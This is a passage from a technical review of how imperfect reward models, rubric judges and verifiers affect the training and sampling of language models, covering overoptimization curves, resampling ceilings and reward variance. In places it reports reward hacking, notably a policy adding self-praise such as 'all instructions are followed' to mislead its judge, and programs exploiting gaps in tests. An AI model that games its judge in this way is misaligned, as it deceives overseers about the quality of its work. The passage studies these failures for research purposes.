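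Policies also learn self-praise without an artificial bonus. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a policy learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. The researchers report that they stopped this by giving the judge two additional criteria for detecting such attempts.

### A misread rubric or a bad rubric

A high rubric score can be misleading because the judge credits a criterion that the response does not meet, or because the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric itself rewards the wrong thing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these two causes by grading the same responses in different ways.

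To find the judge's mistakes, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as met and measured the share that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

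Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit for meeting only part of a criterion, credited claims that the response only implied, or accepted something on the same topic in place of the specific point required. These mistakes push a policy towards responses that mention the right subjects without quite stating what the rubric requires.

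To find faults in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from before and after training, first with the rubric and then without it. On medical questions, the panel preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the model from before training on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

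The probable cause is what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of their weight went to criteria for what a response should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to criteria for whether claims were true or unwanted content was absent. Over training, the share of content criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for truth and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became much longer and contained more false claims. A rubric can therefore act like a length bonus even if no criterion mentions length and the judge isn't biased toward longer responses.

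Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the balance of the rubrics to test this explanation, and they trained only one policy per setting. The panel may also be biased. But language models used as judges often favour longer responses, and that bias would not explain why the panel preferred the shorter ones.

A stronger judge only partly fixes the problem. Replacing the weak judge with the stronger one reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on scientific ones. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each training step on a random subset of the criteria, which makes it harder for the policy to rely on one template that satisfies them all. Random subsets cannot supply a missing criterion, though, so if the rubric never penalises false claims, the policy could still make them without losing reward.

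## How hard can an imperfect reward be optimised before quality falls?

When a developer optimises a policy against an imperfect reward model, the quality of its responses usually rises at first, because most reward models are right more often than wrong. If optimisation continues, quality can level off or fall. The outcome depends mainly on how good the highest-scoring responses are, since a strongly optimised policy produces little else.

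### Where quality peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the measurements that most later work builds on. Buying enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true reward. They used this model to rank 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward.

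The gold reward typically rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. Two simple curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

Best-of-n: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* · *d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* · log *d*)

The fitted numbers *a* and *b* differ between the two methods. Roughly, *a* sets how fast quality improves and *b* how quickly the improvement wears off. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

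- For best-of-n, the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so the peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and its height is *a*²/(4*b*). At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone.
- For reinforcement learning, the slope is *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*, so the peak is at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and its height is *b* times that distance. The gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

With best-of-n, the distance depends only on n. Suppose one ranks all the responses a policy might write by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, but the best of n draws lands at rank *u* with density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n draws. Since log *u* averages −1/*n* over those draws, the result is

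KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

(KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.) The formula assumes that no two responses tie. A yes-or-no verifier produces many ties, so the true divergence is smaller. In the earlier example with eight answers to a fraction problem, the divergence could not exceed log(8/3), or 0.98 nats, because the verifier gave all three accepted responses the same score.

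Best-of-n moves the policy very slowly as n increases, so a developer may never reach the peak. If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.25, the peak would be at *d* = 2, which takes about 150 samples. If a better reward model halved *b*, the peak would move to *d* = 4, which takes about 24 million. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew steadily without slowing down.

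Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It predicted the gold reward well, although the test extended the range of *d* by only 30%.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, *a* stayed about the same as reward models grew, while *b* shrank, which makes the peak both later and higher. More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but training four times on the same data did not help.

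Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from steering than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

At a given distance from the starting model, the KL penalty raised the proxy's score but not the gold reward. The penalty worked like stopping training early, so a developer who uses it to avoid the decline in gold reward still has to find out where that decline starts. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

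KL divergence is also a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because reinforcement learning produced far more of it for the same gain. The two methods looked similar when plotted against the proxy's score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Ordinary noise in the reward model cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings an expected gain in true reward of

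Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The gain is smaller than it looks but never turns into a loss. Quality falls only if the errors get worse at high scores. Gao and colleagues think this is mostly what happened, and give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the preference data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

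A fresh reward model trained on the new policy's responses could correct such errors. If a developer covers the same total distance in *k* stages and trains a new reward model for each, the fitted curve predicts an extra gain of *b* · *d* · log *k*. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same at every stage.

The gold model was a language model from the same family as the proxies, so they may share errors that a person would notice. The experiment also does not account for any difference between what human raters choose and what they want.

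### The same curve without a separate reward model

In *direct preference optimization* (DPO) and similar methods, the developer trains the policy directly on preference pairs, and the policy's probabilities replace a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in quality with three such methods. They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference summaries. With weaker penalties, quality often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then fell.

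Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in *d*, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula.

Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' work. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest was much less prone to it. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because in these methods a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

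### A ceiling on sampling until acceptance

With a yes-or-no verifier, a system can keep drawing responses until the verifier accepts one. Let *s* be the share of the model's responses to a question that are correct, *T* the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and *F* its false-positive rate. A draw is correct and accepted with probability *sT*, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *s*)*F*. The system always returns an accepted response, so its accuracy is

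*sT* / (*sT* + (1 − *s*)*F*)

The number of draws does not appear in this formula because rejected draws only take up time, and each new draw has the same chance of being a false positive as the last. The verifier multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *T*/*F* only once.

The table applies the formula to three verifiers, each with a Youden's J of 0.8, including the strict and lenient ones from the start. The average number of draws is in brackets.

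| Verifier | T | F | Model right 30% of the time | Model right 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 79% (2.9) | 32% (7.1) |
| Strict | 0.8 | 0 | 100% (4.2) | 100% (25) |
| Lenient | 1.0 | 0.2 | 68% (2.3) | 21% (4.2) |

If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, false negatives only delay the acceptance of a correct one, unless the verifier rejects every correct answer the model can write. If it accepts some wrong answers, false negatives also lower the ceiling on accuracy, because they reduce *T*/*F*, the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. False positives usually lower the ceiling more. Raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.2 halves *T*/*F*, while lowering *T* from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces it by only a ninth. False positives matter most on hard questions, where the model writes many wrong answers for each correct one.

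This ceiling is easy to overlook if one measures *coverage*, the chance that at least one sample is correct. *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) cites a study by Brown and colleagues (2024) in which coverage kept growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. For the model that is right 5% of the time, 64 samples include a correct answer 96% of the time, but with the first verifier in the table, the system would return a correct answer only 32% of the time.

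A similar ceiling can apply to training. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that as the KL penalty shrinks, the best policy for a fixed yes-or-no reward approaches the distribution that resampling produces. This is why the correct share in the fraction example could never pass two thirds, the limit the formula also gives for that verifier.

Random errors, however, do not repeat, so the policy can in theory pass the ceiling during training. At the time of use, running the verifier twice and requiring two acceptances could give a similar benefit. With the first verifier in the table, *T*/*F* would rise from 9 to 81 and accuracy on the hard question from 32% to 81%, but the system would need an average of 20 draws instead of about seven. A second run does not help if the verifier is a program that always gives the same verdict on the same answer. A different judge helps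 only if it makes different mistakes, and Kohli found that judges from different companies share many mistakes.

### Why hard questions lower the average

The formula applies to one question at a time, so using a model's average accuracy overestimates the ceiling. Suppose a model is right 55% of the time on half the questions and 5% of the time on the other half, for an average of 30%. With *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.1, the ceilings are 92% and 32%, which average 62%, below the 79% in the table.

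Results for VerifiAgent, a language model that checks answers with tools such as a Python interpreter, fit this pattern. On a set of mathematics problems, 86% of the answers it accepted were correct. Han and colleagues then had GPT-4o answer such problems until VerifiAgent accepted an answer, and took a majority vote if it accepted none within the limit. Accuracy rose from 69.4% to 74.0%, with an average of 1.5 samples per question. It probably stayed well below 86% because the questions that needed more samples were harder. A majority vote over ten samples did slightly worse, at 73.5%. Using a stronger model, o1-mini, as the checker raised accuracy to 78.0%.

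Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied how far resampling can improve accuracy in programming. They let models resample until a program passed the original tests of HumanEval or MBPP, then checked it with the much larger extended test suites. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some weak models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling could bring them up to GPT-4o's level.

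Weaker models may, as Stroebl and colleagues suggest, tend to write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. But the formula predicts the same trend even if every model's wrong programs pass equally often, because weaker models write more wrong programs. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because extended tests sometimes reject correct programs, as Zhang found on MBPP, and this would make accepted programs look worse than they are. Stroebl and colleagues removed the tasks where this was most obvious.

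They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm, for example by introducing a subtle bug. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed the tests lost a set number of points, and finding no passing program earned 0. When that penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though extra attempts carried no penalty.

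A sixth attempt can do harm even though every draw is independent, because models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the tasks that remain, a passing program is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong answer counts four times as much as a correct one, returning an answer is worthwhile only when more than 80% of accepted answers are correct. A system that knew how hard each task was could keep sampling on some tasks and decline others. A limit on attempts is a crude substitute for that knowledge. The best limit varied a lot, and when the penalty for wrong programs was small, it was much higher for the Code Llama models than for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers could not explain this difference.

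### Why small tests miss the ceiling

Many verifiers give a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for acceptance. Raising the threshold lowers both *T* and *F*. Plotting *T* against *F* for every threshold gives the verifier's *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given question, the accuracy of resampling and of best-of-n depends only on the model's initial accuracy and this curve.

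The two ends of the curve matter at different times. With a low threshold, the system accepts almost everything and needs few draws, so early gains depend on the end where *F* is near 1. As the threshold rises, the system draws more samples and accepts only the highest scores. The final accuracy therefore depends on the end where *F* is near 0. If *m* is the slope of the curve there, accuracy approaches

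*ms* / (*ms* + 1 − *s*)

This is the earlier ceiling with *T*/*F* replaced by its value among the very highest scores. If the verifier can still accept some correct responses when it accepts no wrong ones, the ceiling is 100%.

Here are two invented verifiers for a model that is right 30% of the time. The average number of draws is again in brackets.

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted, A | Correct answers accepted, B | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B |
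|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% (1) | 30% (1) |
| 50% | 94% | 94% | 45% (1.6) | 45% (1.6) |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 79% (2.9) | 79% (2.9) |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 79% (29) | 96% (6.4) |

Up to about three draws per question, the two verifiers give identical results. With more draws, accuracy with A never improves, while accuracy with B reaches 96%. Dorner and colleagues prove that, in general, results at a small budget are consistent with any final accuracy from 0% to 100%. If the ROC curve is concave (it only gets flatter as *F* rises) and accuracy is still improving, final accuracy can still be anywhere from the current accuracy to 100%. In their experiments with mathematics problems, verifiers with nearly the same accuracy at small budgets also diverged at larger ones.

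Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many wrong responses. If a verifier accepts none of 100 wrong responses, its false-positive rate could still be about 3%. If a model gets a question right 1% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers, a false-positive rate of 3% limits accuracy to at most 23%, while a rate of 0.1% allows up to 90%. Confirming a rate as low as 0.1% takes about 3,000 wrong responses with no acceptances.

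Dorner and colleagues also compared resampling with best-of-n. Both reach the same final accuracy, but resampling needs fewer draws on average because it can stop as soon as a response scores high enough. Best-of-n has practical advantages, because the number of draws is fixed in advance and they can all be made at once.

### When the top score goes to a wrong answer

If the ROC curve is concave, more resampling never lowers accuracy. Accuracy can fall only if some of the highest-scoring responses are worse than those just below them.

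Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time. A scorer gives correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, except for 1% of wrong answers, which it gives 2. Best-of-n then behaves as follows.

| n | 1 | 4 | 11 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 74% | 91% | 50% | 0.1% |

Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall. The scorer would look excellent in most tests, with a J of 0.99 at a threshold of 1. A system that returned the first response scoring at least 1 would be right 98% of the time, because it would not select for the faulty top scores.

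*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such reversals occur when the verifier's errors are known. It used a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. The system drew up to 75 candidate movements at a time, and a verifier simulated each one and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers made the verifier inaccurate by adding noise to its predicted object positions, or by making its simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. They ran 60 tasks ten times in each setting.

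Averaged over all tasks and all three kinds of verifier error, the share of runs in which the robot completed the task safely rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. With an accurate verifier, it rose to 49.8%. The inaccurate verifiers gave about half of the gain from the accurate verifier, though differences this small could partly be chance. They did less to prevent safety violations, which fell from 10.3% of runs to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% for the accurate verifier.

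In some groups of tasks, results did eventually get worse as the number of candidates grew. In one group involving a simulated human hand, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. But Khattar and colleagues chose these groups because they showed the effect, and this one had only 50 runs per setting.

Another test gives better evidence of the mechanism. On saved decisions, the researchers let the verifier choose only among movements it predicted to be safe. It chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. The larger search found more movements that the verifier wrongly predicted to be safe, and no filter based on those predictions could remove them.

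### Better ways to select

One remedy is to rely less on the highest score. *Soft best-of-n* multiplies each candidate's score by a constant, then picks a candidate with probability proportional to the exponential of the result. A large constant gives ordinary best-of-n, while a constant of zero makes every candidate equally likely. With 75 candidates, Khattar and colleagues found that a moderate constant raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the verifier's simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. With noisy object positions, the gain was only 1.3 points.

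These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers compared several constants on the same tasks, and no constant was best for every error. Soft selection with an inaccurate verifier also did better than ordinary best-of-n with the accurate one. That may be chance, but the "accurate" verifier simulated only five steps ahead, so its top score was an imperfect guide to finishing the task. Khattar and colleagues also tried changing the relative weight of safety and progress, which helped in some groups and made others worse.

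Selection is more sensitive to verifier errors when the verifier judges partial answers and the system builds on those rated highest. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* points out that errors which look harmless at a single step can then grow into complete failures. For example, if a verifier causes a wrong choice 2% of the time at each of 50 steps, and the system can't go back, it completes all 50 without a wrong choice only 36% of the time. The paper studies backtracking, which lets a system undo earlier choices, as a possible remedy.

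In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) limit how strongly selection may favour a response over the model's original probabilities. They also call this limit coverage, but in a different sense from the one above. If a model is right 5% of the time, returning only correct answers makes each of them 20 times as likely as before. With a limit of 5, even a perfect selector could reach only 49% accuracy. Sampling until acceptance ignores this limit, so they propose a rule that sometimes returns a response the verifier rejected. As the limit loosens, the gap between the real and ideal selectors first grows, because the ideal one improves faster. With a good enough verifier, the gap can then narrow until it settles at a level set by the verifier's errors. They conclude that rejection-type rules suit tight limits, while best-of-n suits loose ones.

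All these rules choose among responses the model already writes, but the ceiling also rises if the model gets better at the question. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) has a model invent practice problems related to a hard programming problem, write a reference program for each, and train on them before attempting the original. The verifier for the original problem plays no part in this training. In tests with verifiers that rejected between none and all of the wrong programs, the method's advantage over the best alternative grew as the verifier got weaker. With no verifier, it raised accuracy by 35 percentage points. The comparison used problems that the model, Qwen3-8B, solved at least once but less than 70% of the time in 512 attempts. The method did not help on problems where the model almost never found a correct answer.

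## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better language model?

A more accurate reward model usually produces a better language model, but accuracy only loosely predicts how well a reward model will train a particular policy. Pairwise accuracy doesn't reflect how far apart two scores are or whether the policy would ever write the responses in the test.

### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. The policies were three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, and they wrote long answers to ambiguous factual questions. The researchers trained reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, varying the number of training steps to get a range of accuracies. They then trained policies against these reward models with PPO,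 stopping a run if the policy drifted too far, and graded the results with three separate reward models.

| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

For all three qualities, a reward model of moderate accuracy produced the best policy. Chen and colleagues suggest that policies overfit to the most accurate reward models.

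The evidence for a paradox is weak. The graders were barely more accurate than the best reward models used in training, so they could easily have misjudged which policy was better. Picking the single best policy also favours moderately accurate reward models, because there are many of them and only one most accurate model. If ten reward models were equally good for training, the best policy would, by chance, come from one of the nine less accurate ones 90% of the time.

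The reward model that produced the best language model gave more variable scores than the most accurate reward model for relevance and completeness, but less variable scores for factuality, so the scores don't suggest one simple explanation either.

### How well does accuracy predict the result?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured the link more systematically in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 pairings.

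For each pairing, they optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the "true" reward, then compared how much the true reward rose for each policy. If it rose by 0.6 with the proxy and by 1.0 with direct optimisation, the proxy achieved 60% of the possible gain. The table shows how closely this percentage followed the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of response pairs.

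| Method | Pearson correlation | Spearman (rank) correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Based on the squared Pearson correlations, accuracy accounts for about 57% of the variation in outcomes with best-of-n and 41% with PPO, so reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. The correlation may be weaker in practice, because these ten reward models differed only in their training labels, while real ones also differ in base model, data and biases.

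Accuracy alone would determine how much of a proxy's apparent gain is real if the proxy's only errors were the independent, normally distributed noise described earlier. The real share would be cos²(π × accuracy), or about 10% at an accuracy of 60%, 50% at 75% and 90% at 90%. Wen and colleagues found reward models that did not fit this relationship. With one of the ten models as the true reward, optimising the proxies caused almost no decline in quality. With another, optimising nearly any of the proxies eventually reduced quality, even though some were about as accurate as proxies in the first case.

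Testing more responses per prompt made accuracy a slightly better predictor. When Wen and colleagues went from two responses per prompt to five, the rank correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the margins of error on the two-response figures, but the margins shrank by more than half with five responses. Five responses give ten pairs to compare instead of one, so some of the improvement comes from having more data. When the researchers held the number of human comparisons fixed, extra responses still helped predict best-of-n results but made no significant difference for PPO.

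### Same ranking, different scores

Razin and colleagues offer an explanation for why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher. For a given prompt *x*, they define *reward variance* as the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score:

Var = E[(*r*(*x*, *y*) − mean)²]

The average E is over responses *y* drawn from the policy, so the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. The table shows an invented example with three possible responses, two policies and two reward models.

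| Response | Strong policy writes it | Weak policy writes it | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Fair | 49% | 49% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Bad | 2% | 49% | 0 | 0 |

Both reward models rank the responses perfectly, so each has a pairwise accuracy of 100%. For the strong policy, A's scores have a mean of 0.539 and a variance of 0.204, while B's have a mean of 0.931 and a variance of 0.020. B mostly separates fair responses from bad ones, and the strong policy hardly ever writes bad ones.

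The low variance slows plain policy-gradient training because, in the simplest case, the push on a response equals its probability times the distance of its score from the mean. For the good response, the push is 0.49 × 0.461, or 0.226, with A and 0.49 × 0.069, or 0.034, with B. The strong policy therefore initially learns almost seven times as fast from A as from B.

With the weak policy, the variances are exactly reversed. Training with B quickly moves the policy from bad responses to fair ones, while A scores the two almost the same. Once the weak policy mostly writes fair responses, A becomes the better reward model for training it. The best reward model depends on the policy and can change during training.

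Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward. This minimum time is proportional to *V*^(−1/3), where *V* is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes it ten times as long. The limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the first updates small, and the new proof shows that the updates can't grow quickly enough to make up for it.

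This theorem covers ordinary language models, which write one token at a time. Two further theorems assume a simplified *tabular* policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every complete response, so learning about one response has no direct effect on similar ones:

- For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model teaches arbitrarily slowly, while some almost completely inaccurate one teaches quickly. The inaccurate one can do this by giving a high score to one good response, even if it ranks nearly all the others wrongly.
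- Two groups of starting policies can need different reward models, each of which teaches one group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly.

All three theorems also assume very small training steps and exact updates, calculated from every possible response instead of a sample. They imply that a reward model with almost any level of accuracy may train a language model well or badly, but not that accuracy is harmful.

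GRPO should be less sensitive to low variance, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In the example, 85% of groups of eight responses from the strong policy contain no bad response. In those groups, A and B give identical advantages, because the division removes the difference in how far apart they score good and fair responses. Variance doesn't matter for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

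### Does low variance slow real training?

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt but does not divide by the standard deviation. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as a proxy for the true reward.

The researchers trained five reward models, varying the share of prompts for which the training pairs came from the policy itself. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. The table shows each model's variance and accuracy after they put all the scores on a common scale.

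| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

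The squeezed reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated positively with reward variance (0.83) but negatively with accuracy, both on the policy's own responses (−0.28) and on other models' responses (−0.51). An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

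For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gain from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse. More accurate reward models also typically reached a given level of true reward with less drift from the starting policy.

The artificial sixth model is good evidence that low variance can make a policy learn slowly even when the reward model is accurate. The experiment is less informative about ordinary reward models because, among the five trained ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so either could explain why the policy learned faster with some of them. Razin and colleagues also caution that the negative correlations with accuracy need not hold for other sets of reward models.

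In a second experiment, they trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. No single reward model was best for every policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained with it gained the most on the score it assigned, but this did not carry over to the true reward. High variance speeds up learning, but if the reward model is inaccurate, the policy learns the wrong things faster.

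### Evidence that accuracy matters

The case for accuracy is clearer for verifiers that compare an answer with a reference. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *VerifyBench*, a test of 2,000 responses that people marked as correct or incorrect. They then used five verifiers to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO. Half of the test responses are correct, so Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus 1.

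| Verifier used as the reward | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.22 |
| Math-Verify (rule-based) | 67.0% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 |

Yan and colleagues report significant gains on three mathematics benchmarks with the two most accurate verifiers. They say weaker verifiers may make the policy worse, which they attribute to biased rewards. If errors were random, all five verifiers should improve the policy, because each has a positive J. If one made the policy worse, that would suggest that its errors are systematic or that it is less accurate on this policy's responses than on the test.

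These results do not establish a minimum accuracy that all verifiers need. None of the five verifiers scored between 81% and 92%, and a verifier's average accuracy may differ from its accuracy on the training task. Math-Verify, for example, is right on 85.6% of VerifyBench's numerical answers but only 51.6% of its free-text answers, which matter less in mathematics.

A verifier's measured accuracy also depends heavily on the test. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a family of small models to compare answers with references. On their own test, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, was right 96.9% of the time, slightly ahead of GPT-4o at 96.4%. On VerifyBench, GPT-4o led by 93.2% to 82.5%.

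Higher accuracy on a fixed test can also coincide with worse training, as it did with the verifier that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned. By contrast, the 3-billion-parameter xVerify model in their training run stayed reliable as the policy changed, which a fixed test could not have shown.

### Right for the wrong reasons

A judge that compares two responses can pick the better one by luck or by a superficial cue. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models often made the right choice between two responses but gave a flawed critique. Random guessing would already be right half the time in this task. Models rarely reached a correct mathematical answer through invalid reasoning, because mathematics problems have so many possible answers.

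Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, propose *rationale consistency*, which measures the average share of a human expert's points that the judge also gives. They break the expert's explanation into separate points, ask the judge for its five main reasons, and have another language model match the two lists. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point.

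In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that the expert preferred. The expert gave four reasons, including that the other response broke the length limit and left out the product's name. o3 identified three of these reasons, while o3-mini identified none and instead praised the chosen response for its emoji and for a heading that claimed the advertisements were short enough. The two models had similar accuracy overall, but o3-mini's rationale consistency, which measures how well a model's reasons match the expert's, was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4 on this measure.

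Wang and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO, using two different rewards. The first was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second multiplied this by a score for the judge's reasons, so the reward for a wrong verdict was still 0. The score is higher when the reasons that match the expert's come first. For example, suppose the expert gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The share of the judge's reasons that match so far is 1/1 at the first reason and 2/3 at the third, so the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42.

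Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. With verdicts alone, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

Finally, Wang and colleagues trained the same starting policy separately with a judge of each kind. The table shows the judges' accuracy on two tests and the resulting policies' scores on Arena Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests.

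| | Before training | Judge trained on verdicts | Judge trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy, RM-Bench | – | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Judge's accuracy, JudgeBench | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Policy's score, hard prompts | 12.6% | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| Policy's score, creative writing | 41.1% | 62.0% | 69.1% |

The gain in creative writing is well outside the reported confidence intervals, but the intervals for hard prompts overlap. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to more careful checking of requirements such as word limits. That is plausible, but the judge with better reasons was also more accurate on both tests, and that accuracy could explain the better policy. Separating these explanations would require two judges that are equally accurate on the policy's responses but differ in rationale consistency.

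The written reasons may also not have produced the verdict, since a judge can choose a winner first and justify the choice afterwards. The results are stronger evidence that training on reasons makes a judge more accurate on new tests. The two kinds of judge chose the right response almost equally often during training, and differed only on outside benchmarks.

### What to measure besides accuracy

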